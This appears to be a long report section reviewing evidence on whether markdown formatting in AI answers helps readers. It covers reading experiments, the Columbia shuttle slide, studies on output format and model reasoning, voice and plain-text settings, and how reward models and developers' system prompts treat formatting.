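RM-Bench and similar benchmarks show how often formatting outweighs correctness, but not whether it helps readers. Psychologists and web designers have tested this for decades, mostly with textbook passages, briefing sheets and websites. Some timed how long readers took to find a fact. Others tested what readers remembered or whether they understood how the facts connect, or asked whether they liked the text. A layout can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another.

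### The Nebraska website

Guides to web writing still quote a 1997 experiment by John Morkes and Jakob Nielsen. In their research, 79% of test users always scanned a new page and only 16% read it word by word (Nielsen, 1997, *How Users Read on the Web*). Morkes and Nielsen then wrote five versions of a website about Nebraska and gave users the same tasks on each.

| Version | Change from the original | Gain in usability |
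|---|---|---|
| Promotional | None | 0% |
| Concise | About half as many words | 58% |
| Scannable | Same text in a layout that is easier to scan | 47% |
| Objective | Neutral wording in place of boasts | 27% |
| Combined | All three changes | 124% |

The scannable version of the sample paragraph kept every word and put six tourist attractions, with their visitor numbers, in a bulleted list. According to Wylie Communications' *Increases understanding, memory, satisfaction* (2023), this version of the page also had subheads and bold text, so the 47% can't be credited to any one feature.

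The usability score also combined users' speed and errors in finding facts, such as the date Nebraska became a state, with their recall of attractions and their answers to questions such as how frustrated they had felt. Nielsen's column doesn't break down the scannable version's gain, so the gain could have come mostly from faster searching or mostly from better ratings. None of the sample questions concerned how one fact about Nebraska related to another.

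*Writers Unite*, in the marketing trade publication ClickZ, objected that the original paragraph was a list of facts written as a sentence, and would have worked better as a list in any medium. The criticism is fair, because the sample shows that bullets suit six parks and their visitor numbers but provides little evidence about explanations or advice. However, ClickZ attributed the 124% gain to bullets and the removal of promotional language, when that version was also much shorter. Cutting the text produced the largest gain of any single change. The three separate gains add up to 132%, slightly more than the gain from combining the changes.

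A later redesign also made web content concise, scannable and neutral at the same time, so it can't isolate the effect of layout either. According to the summary in MERLOT's *Web Writing*, its measured usability was 159% higher than the original's, and users did better on time, errors, memory and satisfaction. The two results don't support the usual chatbot style, because chatbots' more heavily formatted answers also tend to be longer, while the best Nebraska page had bullets and far fewer words.

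### Headings and memory

*Effects of Organizational Signals on Free Recall of Expository Text* (Lorch and Lorch, 1996) reports experiments in which college students read a text with or without headings, overviews and summaries, then recalled as much of it as they could. Two of the experiments involved 139 students. The signals changed what the students recalled, but often not how much.

Lorch and Lorch found that adding headings, overviews and summaries to a text changed which content students remembered and how they organized it when the text's topics had a complex structure, but made no difference when the structure was simple. Because the three were used together, these two comparisons can't isolate the effect of headings.

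*Effects of headings on text recall and summarization* (Lorch and Lorch) tested headings on their own. Headings helped people recall unfamiliar topics but not familiar ones. In a second experiment, people summarized the text. Headings had more influence on whether they included a topic when the text discussed it only briefly.

For chatbot answers, that last result could be good or bad. A header can stop a reader from overlooking a short but important warning, but it can also make a minor point seem more important than it is. A chatbot that gives every point its own header doesn't distinguish important points from minor ones.

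Headings seem to work partly by giving readers an outline. In *Effects of Headings on Text Processing Strategies*, college students read a text on 12 topics, with or without headings. The researchers had trained half of them to build a mental outline as they read. Students who had the headings, the training or both remembered the topics and their organization better than those who had neither. Readers who build their own outline can therefore get some of the benefit of headings. The 2012 review *Understanding How Headings Influence Text Processing* also lists better memory for a text's organization among the demonstrated effects of headings.

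In experiments, giving readers a ready-made outline with a text also helped, raising scores by an average of 0.61 standard deviations on memory tests and 0.34 on comprehension tests. A typical reader with an outline would do better than about 73% of readers without one on memory, and about 63% on comprehension. Headings scattered through a text may help less, because an outline shows the whole structure in one place.

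These results suggest that headings are more useful in a long report with a dozen topics than in a typical chatbot answer, which is seldom long enough to have a complex structure. The subject may also matter, because headings helped recall when the topic was unfamiliar, and people often ask chatbots about things they don't know.

### Highlighting the right words and the wrong ones

Bold text in a chatbot's answer resembles textbook highlighting done by someone else. In research going back to 1938, students scored 0.44 standard deviations higher on average on both memory and comprehension tests when an instructor had marked the important material. That would put a typical reader of the marked text ahead of about 67% of those who read it unmarked. Students who did their own highlighting gained 0.36 standard deviations in memory but had no reliable gain in comprehension.

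The benefit depends on marking the right words. College students understood passages less well when someone had highlighted unimportant material, and they also judged their own understanding poorly. In two later experiments, each with 30 students, the harm disappeared when the students traced the text with a finger or used their own highlighter, presumably because this made them pay attention to the whole passage instead of following the existing marks.

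*DxHF* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing AI answers, cites work by Joshi and Vogel in which people read better when the number of highlighted words was limited. Bold labels on every list item, as in Lambert's Tülu 3 example, may help a reader find an item, but they don't show which one matters most.

The matched-pair tests of reward models and AI judges don't distinguish well-placed bold from badly placed bold. A better test would add a third version of each text, with the bold moved to unimportant words. A judge that rewards bold only when it is useful should score the well-placed version highest and the badly placed version lowest. A judge that rewards bold regardless of placement would score both bold versions above the plain one.

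### Lists and paragraphs

*An investigation into the effect of formatting manipulations on reading* (Campbell, 1999) compares lists with paragraphs in the most detail of these experiments. The work began at a BBC call center in Glasgow, where staff looked up answers in briefing sheets while callers waited. Participants read documents like these sheets, then searched them for answers to specific questions.

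Campbell expected bullets to help, but people read fewer words per minute on all seven pages when the whole text was in bullets. They were also slower to search afterwards than people who had first read ordinary paragraphs. In the on-screen experiment, both groups were equally fast when the answer was on the page, but the bullet group was slower when the answer wasn't there. Campbell concludes that people remembered the content less well after reading it in bullets, which would explain why they took longer to rule out a page.

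Lists did better when each group of bullets followed an introductory "stem" sentence. People read these lists fluently and, once they had read the document, searched it faster than they did with plain paragraphs. Layout made no difference to how well people found information on a page they were seeing for the first time.

That finding seems to conflict with the Nebraska experiment, in which users of the scannable site did better overall. But that site also had subheads and bold text, which may guide a search better than bullets do, and the usability score covered more than search. Both sets of results can be right if bullets alone do little to help readers find a fact in text they haven't read.

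A short example shows why a list can help with one question and not another. Here is a notice from an imaginary museum in prose:

> Staff start the heating at 7 and the main hall takes three hours to warm up, so the museum now opens at 10 instead of 9. School groups therefore arrive at 10:30 instead of 9, and the café serves lunch at 12:30 instead of 12 to fit around them.

And as a list:

> - **Heating:** starts at 7, takes three hours
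> - **Opening time:** 10 (previously 9)
> - **School groups:** arrive at 10:30 (previously 9)
> - **Café lunch:** 12:30 (previously 12)

A visitor who wants to know when the café serves lunch can scan the four labels in the list and stop at the last one. In the prose, the answer is in the final sentence, after several other times that could be mistaken for it.

If the manager asks whether lunch could go back to 12 with a new boiler that warmed the hall in two hours, a reader of the prose can work out that it could. The hall would be warm by 9, so the museum could open then, the school groups could come earlier, and the café would no longer have to fit around their later visit. The list gives the same times without the reasons. A careful reader might notice that 7 plus three hours is 10 and guess that the heating determines the opening time, but nothing in the list connects the school groups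 to lunch.

This loss came from condensing the sentences into labels and times, not from the bullets themselves. The condensing removed the "so" and the phrase "to fit around them". A short stem sentence such as "Each of these times depends on the one before" would restore most of the argument. This may partly explain why Campbell's stem sentences helped, although Campbell measured reading and search, not reasoning.

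The example also shows a weakness in tests that have a model rewrite a list as prose or prose as a list. An editor who checks only that both versions contain the same facts would pass this pair, even though the list leaves out the reasons. A judge that preferred the prose would then look biased against lists, when the missing reasons might explain its preference.

This outcome has the least evidence of the four. Comprehension tests in the highlighting and outline experiments may include questions about how points connect, but the averages don't separate them from questions about single facts. None of these experiments compares a list with a paragraph on questions like the manager's, even though chatbots use lists for advice and explanations, where the reasons often matter more than the items.

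### Readers of AI answers

No one appears to have published an experiment in which people read the same AI answer with and without markdown and then took a comprehension test. The nearest equivalent is in *HoT* (2025), which introduces a method that makes a language model highlight facts in a question and the parts of its answer that rely on them. The researchers took 120 highlighted answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong, and made plain versions by removing the highlighting. They then asked 63 students to judge whether ten answers each were correct, with at most two minutes per answer. Each student saw either only highlighted answers or only plain ones.

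| | Highlighted | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Accuracy when the answer was correct | 84% | 79% |
| Accuracy when the answer was wrong | 55% | 72% |

Students with highlights decided faster, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students who saw plain text. If the spreads reported in *HoT* are standard deviations between students and the groups were about equal in size, this 17-point difference is about 2.6 standard errors and unlikely to be chance. The gain in accuracy on correct answers is less than one standard error.

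*HoT* argues that highlighting would still improve accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. By the figures in the table, that holds only if more than about 75% of answers are correct. Even then, accuracy gives equal weight to accepting a right answer and catching a wrong one, while someone who checks an answer before acting on it mainly wants to catch mistakes.

The experiment shows that a visual change to an AI answer can make people both more trusting and less accurate, as would be expected if readers take a careful-looking layout as evidence of careful work. The change it tested was highlights that link an answer to a question, which differ from bold text and headers, so the numbers may not carry over to markdown.

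In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded how people read AI answers in a more natural setting. They used webcams to estimate where 59 paid online workers looked while asking chatbots about topics of their choice. The workers gave more attention to the beginning of an answer than to the rest. Some read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then turned back, and some barely read the answer. Arena voters may be no more thorough, since they are unpaid and, unlike these workers, don't have to spend at least 90 seconds on a topic.

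The researchers also added an instruction to answer in bullet points to randomly chosen prompts. Knowing whether a prompt contained this instruction didn't help their model predict which of two answers a worker would prefer. This is weak evidence that workers don't favor bullets. The model's input recorded the instruction rather than the number of bullets in each answer, and chatbots often use bullets without being told to. If both chatbots in a comparison received the instruction, it couldn't have favored either of them. The study also had only 695 comparisons, and even the best model predicted just 64% of them correctly.

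Chang and colleagues asked the workers to rate their knowledge of each topic before and after the conversation, but left the ratings for later analysis. Because the instruction to use bullets was random, the ratings could show whether bulleted answers make people feel better informed, though not whether they learn more.

*Visual Embellishments are Potential Distractions in Double-Column Reading* (2026), another eye-tracking study, tested visual additions to the text of two-column pages and asked three comprehension questions about each passage. It had only six participants, all with graduate-level education, so it could only have detected a very large effect on comprehension.

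### Feeling that a text is easy

The evidence is mixed on whether people best understand the texts they find easiest. If they do, votes and ratings are a reasonable substitute for comprehension tests. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants saw two AI answers, one objectively better than the other, and chose the one they trusted more. Many chose the worse answer when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable. Trust isn't the same as ease, but readers usually rely on some impression of this kind when they vote.

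Four other experiments measured both performance and people's own impressions. The largest, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts or versions in which a language model had simplified the wording but left the layout unchanged. *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (2024) tested interactive and fixed versions of a display that made key words stand out and faded the rest. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) compared AI output in a chat panel with the same kind of output in a document's margin. In Campbell's last experiment, people tried to locate information on blurred versions of pages they had read earlier.

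| Change | Measured performance | Readers' impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler wording | 3.9 percentage points more questions right | Easier by 0.33 on a 5-point scale |
| Key words emphasized | Nearly one more question right out of four (interactive version); faster (fixed version) | Generally preferred both versions to the ordinary text |
| AI output in the margin | No significant difference in comprehension or time | 17 of 26 ranked it first |
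| Paragraphs instead of bullets, on blurred pages | No significant difference in accuracy | More confident with paragraphs |

Impressions and performance improved together in the first two experiments and with Nebraska's neutral wording. In the other two experiments, people had a preference or felt more confident without doing measurably better. Both were small, so they could have missed a modest difference in performance. The preference for margin notes is also uncertain, since 17 or more of 26 people would favor the same one of two equally good options about one time in six.

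In Campbell's results, people were more confident in their more accurate answers within each layout. But paragraphs made people more confident without making them more accurate, so confidence was a worse guide to accuracy between layouts than within one. Similarly, a reader may have a good sense of which parts of an answer were hard to follow and still be wrong about whether bullets would have helped.

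Research on software and websites hasn't settled how closely users' satisfaction follows their performance. A survey of published studies found mostly weak correlations between measures of usability, while a later analysis of industrial tests found strong ones when it compared the measures task by task. The relationship probably depends on whether users can tell when they have failed. Someone who can't find a museum's opening hours knows it at once, but someone who has misunderstood an explanation may not. Nobody tested what Soumik's two annotators had understood, so their choices measure only what they liked.

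## Bullet points and lost reasoning in the Columbia shuttle slides

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. During the 16-day mission, engineers tried to estimate the possible damage. One slide from their analysis is now the best-known example used to argue against bullet points. Its critics say the slide lost its reasoning in much the same way as the museum list in the previous section.

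### The slide and its critics

Engineers from NASA, Boeing and another contractor formed a Debris Assessment Team. They used Crater, a model that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the tiles that protect a shuttle from heat. On January 24 they briefed the staff of NASA's Mission Evaluation Room with slides from Boeing, one of which appears in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Its title was "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Shortened and in plainer words, it went roughly like this:

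> **Test data suggest that the model errs on the safe side**
>
> - Engineers reviewed the existing tests of foam on tiles
>   - Crater greatly overestimated penetration of the tile coating
>     - Foam needs a lot of energy to break through the coating
>       - Tests show that it can, with enough mass and speed
>     - Once through, foam can do significant damage
>   - The flight was well outside the tested conditions
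>     - Foam in flight: 1,920 cubic inches; foam in the test: 3

The last line matters most. The engineers thought the foam was 640 times larger than the pieces in the tests, so the tests couldn't show whether Crater was cautious about a strike of this size. (Later analysis put the ratio at 400, which doesn't change the point.)

The Board's criticism drew on an analysis by Edward Tufte of Yale, an expert on presenting information. The full slide had 11 simple sentences on six levels of hierarchy, counting the title. Tufte thought a better title would have been "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models". The slide also used "significant" or "significantly" five times with different meanings, and in one line "it" stood for damage to the tiles. The Board concluded that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realizing that it concerned a threat to life. NASA officials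 had repeatedly given the investigators slides instead of technical reports, which the Board saw as an example of the agency's "problematic methods of technical communication".

Some of these faults, such as the misleading title and the vague pronoun, would do the same harm in a paragraph. The bullets also didn't give the warning an especially low rank. In the Board's copy, the line about flight conditions starts with the same dash as the line about Crater's overestimates. But the slide presents the two lines as separate findings, even though the one about flight conditions undermines the other. Someone writing prose would probably have needed a "but" or "however" to connect them.

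The indentation is also ambiguous because it marks both exceptions and evidence. The line saying that foam can break through is an exception to the line above it, while the foam volumes are evidence for the line above them.

### Whether the format was to blame

The designer William Drenttel objected in Design Observer (2003) that Tufte "again wants to blame bad information design", as in Tufte's earlier work on the loss of the shuttle Challenger. The Board's account gives several reasons to doubt that a better layout would have saved Columbia.

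The mission's managers didn't see the slides at the meeting where they discussed the damage, though some may have received them by email. An hour after the engineers' 40-minute briefing, Don McCormack, who ran the Mission Evaluation Room, summarized it aloud in an item that lasted three minutes. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size and where it had hit, but said the analysis gave no sign of a burn-through. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, took this to mean the damage would need repairs after landing. According to the Board, nobody asked a technical question or requested a written analysis.

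The slides could still have done harm earlier by giving McCormack too reassuring a picture, but the engineers themselves had concluded, despite their doubts, that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight. Two days later Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, sent an email, mostly in full sentences, about a further case. Rocha worried that Ham thought all the work was finished, although McCormack had told the meeting that one case remained. In the email, Rocha still concluded that there was no safety issue.

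The briefing concentrated on the tiles, but according to the Board's executive summary, reprinted by Spaceflight Now, the fatal breach was in the wing's leading edge, which consists of carbon panels. (In his notes on the slide, Tufte blames damage to the tiles.) A clearer slide might have made someone distrust the whole analysis, but it wouldn't have pointed to the panels.

Managers had also turned down requests for images of the wing, so the engineers had to prove the danger without seeing the damage. Shuttles had lost foam before and landed safely, so NASA had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. The Board covered the slide on one page of its report and gave organizational causes like these as much weight as the physical one.

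In *powerpoint does rocket science and better techniques for technical reports*, Tufte doesn't blame slides for everything. He estimates that failures of analysis on the ground contributed to about 1.3 of the two shuttle losses. The same page criticizes NASA's slides for a 2006 launch, whose bullets show "effects without causes", and raises the question of whether PowerPoint had weakened good engineering or whether there were "deeper intellectual failures". It's hard to tell which from a real case, because people who analyze a problem carelessly are likely to present it carelessly too.

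Neither Tufte nor the Board appears to have tested whether readers would have noticed the problem if the slide had been written as a paragraph. The reading experiments in the previous section gave mixed results for bullets, and none used engineering slides. The Columbia slide therefore illustrates how a list can hide a contradiction, but it is weak evidence that the list caused the decision.

### Bullet lists in 3M's business plans

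Five years before the accident, Shaw, Brown and Bromiley explained in *Strategic Stories* how lists lose reasoning. Shaw was head of planning at 3M and had reviewed hundreds of its business plans, most of which were bullet lists. The article argues that a list can express only order in time, order of importance, or membership in the same set, and only one of these at a time. Readers have to supply any other connection, such as a cause or a condition.

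One plan had three objectives: increase market share by 25%, profits by 30% and new products to ten a year. Shaw and colleagues give three strategies that fit this list. Better marketing could raise market share, and the resulting profits could pay for new products. New products could instead come first and raise both market share and profits. Or unexpected profits could pay for advertising and product development, which would increase market share. Two managers could approve the list without realizing that they had different strategies in mind.

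Shaw and colleagues admit that this vagueness can be politically useful, since people with different views can all accept the same list. It could also help a chatbot win votes, because readers who would disagree about the reasons for a piece of advice can each fill in their own.

Lists also make points of unequal importance look equal. Another 3M plan listed six bullets under the goal of reducing costs. One was to cut three jobs, while another was to "determine vision for traditional products", which might change the whole business. Numbering the bullets by importance would help, but wouldn't show how one depends on another.

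Brigadier General H. R. McMaster made a similar complaint about military briefings in a New York Times article that Tufte reproduces. He thought a list of a conflict's causes leaves out how political, economic and ethnic forces affect one another.

Shaw and colleagues recommend writing plans as narratives that describe the situation, the obstacle and how the company will overcome it. One 3M manager said of a narrative plan, "If there's a flaw in the logic, it glares right out at you." But the article reports no measurements, and its main example isn't a fair comparison. It expands three bullets about a graphics business into several hundred words of narrative, adding competitors' market shares and details of new technology, so the narrative has more information as well as more connections between points. The article also praises narratives for getting employees excited about a plan, which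 is a reason for caution because a good story can make readers overlook a weak step in the reasoning.

### A faulty step in prose and in bullets

Here is a five-sentence argument from an imaginary clinic:

> The vaccine is usable only if it has stayed below 8 °C. The fridge alarm sounds when the temperature rises above 8 °C, unless the power is off. The power was off for six hours on Sunday night. The alarm did not sound that night. Therefore the vaccine stayed below 8 °C, and the nurses can use it.

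The last sentence doesn't follow. The alarm can't sound without power, so its silence on Sunday night says nothing about the temperature. A chatbot might condense the argument like this:

> - **Temperature limit:** 8 °C
> - **Fridge alarm:** sounds above 8 °C
> - **Power cut:** Sunday night, six hours
> - **Alarm on Sunday:** did not sound
> - **Vaccine:** stayed below 8 °C, safe to use

The list hides the flaw in the reasoning by omitting two things. The line about the alarm no longer includes "unless the power is off", so the silent alarm looks like good evidence. Restoring those words would help, but the last line is also missing its "therefore". The prose presents the vaccine's temperature as a conclusion from the four sentences before it, while the list presents it as another fact, so a reader could assume that a nurse had checked a thermometer. The bold labels make this worse by making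 a guess look like a measurement.

As with the museum notice, the harm comes from condensing the text. The fault would be just as easy to see if each of the five original sentences had a bullet in front of it. But lists encourage fragments more than paragraphs do. Fragments are harmless in packing instructions or opening hours, where there is no "unless" or "therefore" to lose.

A judge that looks for mistakes could notice the invalid step in the prose but miss that the list states no support for its conclusion. A judge that penalizes only visible errors would prefer the list, and training on its choices would reward a chatbot for leaving out its reasoning when the reasoning is bad.

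### Language models that reason in lists

Shaw and colleagues think that bullets also harm the writer. In their view "writing is thinking", and a list lets a planner skip some of the thinking. This could also apply to language models, which work out many answers by writing down the steps. A model that writes fragments instead of connected sentences might reason worse as well as explain itself worse.

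No one appears to have published a direct test in which models solve the same problems in lists and in paragraphs. *ListQA* (2026) requires answers in list form, but it tests whether models can recall facts. In *Beyond Natural Language* (2024), models that could choose their reasoning format often moved towards lists, tables and logical expressions, especially on logic problems. Those choices don't show whether lists make models more accurate.

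Most of the research concerns forced output formats such as JSON, a notation that software uses to exchange data. JSON is stricter than a bulleted answer because it requires named fields, brackets and quotation marks in exactly the right places. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that such requirements made models reason worse, and two studies from 2026 looked at why.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models 100 hard math problems under three conditions. The models either reasoned freely, had to fill in a detailed JSON form, or had to cover the same points as the form in ordinary prose. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

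| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Using JSON had almost no effect on how many problems the strongest of these models solved, but the other two solved far fewer. Haiku's loss came largely from running out of space, but GPT-4o-mini's loss persisted even with four times as much space. Haiku solved 82% of the problems when it reasoned freely first and then converted its solution to JSON, compared with 54% when it did both at once. Fan also cites a 2026 study that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which fits the small effects on easy problems.

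Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested four formats, including Markdown, in *The Format Tax*. Across six open models and three sets of problems, accuracy averaged 61.5% with no required format, 58.6% with Markdown and 56.4% with JSON. These figures come from runs where the models were told which format to use but no software enforced it. Three of the four closed models lost little or no accuracy on average.

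However, the Markdown condition required only two headers, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, so it didn't test the effect of bullets. The models could write paragraphs under each header, and some still did slightly worse.

Length may be part of the reason. Across all formats, 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the same model's free answer to the same question. Right answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed the most, whether the answer got shorter or longer. Lists could have a similar effect if they also lead models to write less of their reasoning, but the study doesn't show that they do.

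The closest thing to direct evidence about layout comes from one small model, Nemotron 3 Nano. When it could answer logic puzzles in any format, it often began with a Markdown table and filled it in before working through the clues, and early mistakes in the table led to others. Requiring JSON made it reason in order first, and its accuracy rose by 8.4 points. A model's default layout can therefore do more harm than one a developer imposes, if the default makes the model commit to an answer too early.

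Lee and colleagues found, like Fan, that most of the loss disappeared when models reasoned before formatting. When the open models answered freely and then reformatted the result, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. Many chatbots now reason in a hidden passage before they write the visible answer, so bullets in that answer probably do little harm to the reasoning. They are more likely to be a problem for readers, who see the conclusion without the steps needed to check it.

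Lists in instructions to models are a separate matter. In *EffGen* (2026), rewriting instructions as bullets raised the smallest model's score from 52.3% to 58.1% and the largest's from 76.8% to 78.4%. Its example is a set of tasks, such as searching for information and citing sources, so putting it in bullets removes little reasoning. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared prose, plain text, Markdown and tables for instructions, and found that the best format depended on the model and the input length.

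RM-Bench can't show whether judges miss faulty reasoning more often in lists, because a judge that picks the wrong answer may have noticed the mistake but given it too little weight. A better test would show judges the same faulty argument, such as the clinic's, as prose, as bulleted full sentences and as condensed bullets, and ask them what is wrong with it. If they did worse only with the condensed bullets, the missing words would be the cause. If they also did worse with the bulleted full sentences, the layout itself would be distracting them.

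## Answers for voice, plain text and conversation, where markdown does not fit

Lists and tables only help readers who can see them, and many people who use language models can't. A smart speaker reads the answer aloud, a text message shows the raw asterisks, and some answers go to software instead of a person. Most votes come from people looking at a chat window, and the formatting that would win their votes can make an answer useless in these other settings.

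### One timetable on a screen, in a text message and through a speaker

Suppose someone asks which ferries run on Saturday and which of them take bicycles. In a chat window that renders markdown, a table works well:

> | Departs | Arrives | Bicycles |
> |---|---|---|
> | 8:10 | 9:00 | Yes |
> | 11:40 | 12:30 | No |
> | 15:20 | 16:10 | Yes |

The traveler can run a finger down the last column and stop at "Yes". If the ferry company sends the same answer as a text message, the phone shows this:

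```
| Departs | Arrives | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| 8:10 | 9:00 | Yes |
| 11:40 | 12:30 | No |
| 15:20 | 16:10 | Yes |
```

Deleting the bars and hyphens doesn't repair the message. It leaves lines such as "8:10 9:00 Yes", and the reader has to work out what "Yes" refers to. The words have to change as well:

```
Saturday ferries
8:10, arrives 9:00, bikes OK
11:40, arrives 12:30, no bikes
15:20, arrives 16:10, bikes OK
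```

A plain-text answer can still be a list, because text messages keep line breaks even though they don't render markdown.

A smart speaker needs different wording again:

> Three ferries run on Saturday. You can take a bike on the ten past eight and the twenty past three, but not on the eleven forty. They all take fifty minutes.

A listener can't look back up a column, so this version groups the ferries by what the traveler asked about and replaces three arrival times with one journey time. It has the same information as the table, but on a screen it would be slower to check, especially with ten ferries instead of three. Which version is better depends on where the answer will appear, which isn't clear from the traveler's question.

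A program that books the ticket needs data in a fixed form, such as a field called "departs" followed by a time. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* describes Structured Outputs, a feature that makes a model return JSON, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes a similar one. A strict program can fail to read an otherwise correct answer if it includes an opening sentence or the markdown symbols that mark a code block.

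### Screen readers and personal conversations

Many blind people use screen readers, which turn a display into speech or braille. The formatting that suits a screen reader is almost the opposite of what suits a smart speaker, because a screen reader works from the structure of the page. If the chat window turns markdown into real web headings, lists and tables, the user can jump between headings, hear how many items a list has, and hear the column name with each cell. The ferry table then works well, and a long unbroken paragraph may be harder to navigate.

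If the software doesn't render markdown symbols, the user may hear "vertical bar" over and over. Some formatting does little for screen-reader users even when rendered. Many screen readers don't announce bold unless the user turns that on. They usually read emojis out by name, so a list with a check-mark emoji before every item soon becomes tedious.

Markdown can be wrong for a personal conversation even when the software renders it correctly. If someone writes that their father died on Tuesday and they don't know what to do first, an answer with the headers "Immediate steps" and "Paperwork" might give the right advice but read like a leaflet.

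### Why a judge can miss the setting

Reward models and AI judges usually receive only a prompt and one or two answers, with no information about whether the answer will be shown on a screen, played through a speaker or passed to a program. The human labels come largely from people who read rendered markdown, as voters on Arena and Showdown do.

Some settings are clear from the prompt. A judge can learn that a message about a death is personal, or that a text to a landlord should be in plain text, and the French votes suggest that people's liking for bold varies by task. But the judge can't tell from the wording of the ferry question whether the traveler typed or spoke it.

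A judge that can't distinguish two settings has to apply one preference to both. For example, suppose that 80% of the labels come from people reading rendered answers, who choose the formatted version 65% of the time. The other 20% come from people who hear the answer or see raw symbols, and they choose the formatted version only 20% of the time. Overall, the formatted version wins

0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 20% = 56%

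A reward model that learned even this slight preference would choose the formatted version in every matched pair, agreeing with 65% of the labels from the first group and 20% of those from the second. A model that received the setting as input could agree with 65% of the first group's labels and 80% of the second's.

Neither collecting more labels from listeners nor removing the format preference would solve this. If listeners supplied more than a third of the labels, the overall preference would flip to plain text, and the judge would favor the wrong format for people reading on screens. A reward model with a format win rate of 50% in both settings would agree with only half the labels in each.

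Arena partly addresses this by fitting a separate regression for each leaderboard, and it did not adjust the search leaderboard for style when style seemed to work differently there. But every visitor to those leaderboards still reads the answers on a screen. Showdown had the opposite mismatch when it displayed o3's plain-text answers, written for developers' software, in an app that rendered markdown.

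Spoken answers are also at a disadvantage because they usually need to be short. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer the opening messages of conversations about tasks or daily life. They gave the models either no style instruction or a single one, such as "concise" or "friendly". An AI judge, Qwen3-8B, then compared each styled answer with a neutral one on 12 qualities.

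| Instruction | More helpful than the neutral answer | More expert than the neutral answer |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 23.2% | 25.6% |
| Be efficient | 33.8% | 37.8% |

The judge may have been right, since short answers often leave out something useful and nothing in the setup called for brevity. But a developer who used this kind of judge to train a voice assistant would be rewarding answers that are too long to listen to. The study didn't vary markdown, so it doesn't show how much formatting would add to the problem.

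### What developers tell their models

Developers can account for the setting in a system prompt, which is text they place before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, but Willison (2026) points out that it does not publish those for Claude Code and Cowork.

Anthropic has changed its rule on lists several times in 2026. In the April 16 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, included in *System Prompts*, Anthropic told Claude not to use bullets or numbered lists in reports, documents and explanations unless the user asked for them. Bullets had to be at least a sentence or two long, which would have ruled out most of the fragments that leave out reasoning.

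By July 24, Anthropic had relaxed this. Its *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the French page for a newer model, allows lists when the user asks or when the content is "multifaceted enough that they help with clarity". Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated September 1, has the same rule and keeps an older ban on bullets when Claude declines a request. The prompt also rules out formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats, because it makes them feel more formal and professional.

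Anthropic tells Claude to use lists when people ask for them and to avoid formatting in emotional chats, but doesn't say which instruction takes priority. The two conflict if the person whose father died asks for a checklist of whom to call, as they might. A list is easy to work through when it's difficult to concentrate, so it would be unkind to refuse one for the sake of tone.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated November 9, says people can talk to Claude in voice mode, including in the car, but its instructions on tone and formatting contain no exception for speech. Anthropic may add one separately when someone turns voice mode on.

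The app's prompts don't apply to software that other developers build on Claude, so those developers have to describe the setting themselves. In *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic advises them to give the reason for a rule. Its example is an instruction to avoid ellipses because a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and won't be able to pronounce them. The explanation also gives the model a reason to leave out tables and asterisks, which a ban on ellipses alone wouldn't cover.

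The same guide suggests stating what the answer should look like, such as flowing paragraphs, instead of forbidding markdown. It also says that removing markdown from the instructions can reduce markdown in the answers. Apps that show plain text need a separate rule for mathematics, because Claude models write equations in LaTeX and readers would see raw code such as `\frac{}{}` in place of a fraction.

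OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes a section on style. When OpenAI announced an update in early 2025, it said the section aims for "clarity and usability", whether the answer consists of bullet points, code or a voice conversation. OpenAI made plain text GPT-5's default in the API because some developers' applications may not be able to render markdown, according to the passage quoted in *FYI*. This is a cautious choice when the model has no information about the display, since raw symbols in a text message are probably worse than missing bold in a chat window.

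OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, from spring 2026, includes a sample instruction that begins "Let formatting serve comprehension." The instruction makes plain paragraphs the default for conversation, explanations, reports and documentation. It reserves headers, bold and lists for when the user wants them, the answer compares or ranks things, or prose would be harder to scan. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, for its latest models, has no general rule on markdown but suggests telling the model to consider who will read the emails, messages and documents it drafts.

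Both companies have therefore written instructions that ask for less formatting than many judges reward. In its sample instruction, Anthropic tells the model that using prose instead of "excessive formatting" will improve user satisfaction. Arena voters prefer somewhat more formatting on average, but their votes can't show where it becomes excessive, so they don't directly contradict Anthropic's claim.

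### When instructions and training disagree

A written instruction may have to work against what the model learned in training. Suppose a developer tells a model not to use markdown, and one answer follows the instruction while another doesn't. Many reward models will score the formatted answer higher if their input leaves out the instruction, and training on those scores would teach the model to ignore it. The reward model's input must include the system prompt, but this helps only if the training labels favor answers that follow its instructions.

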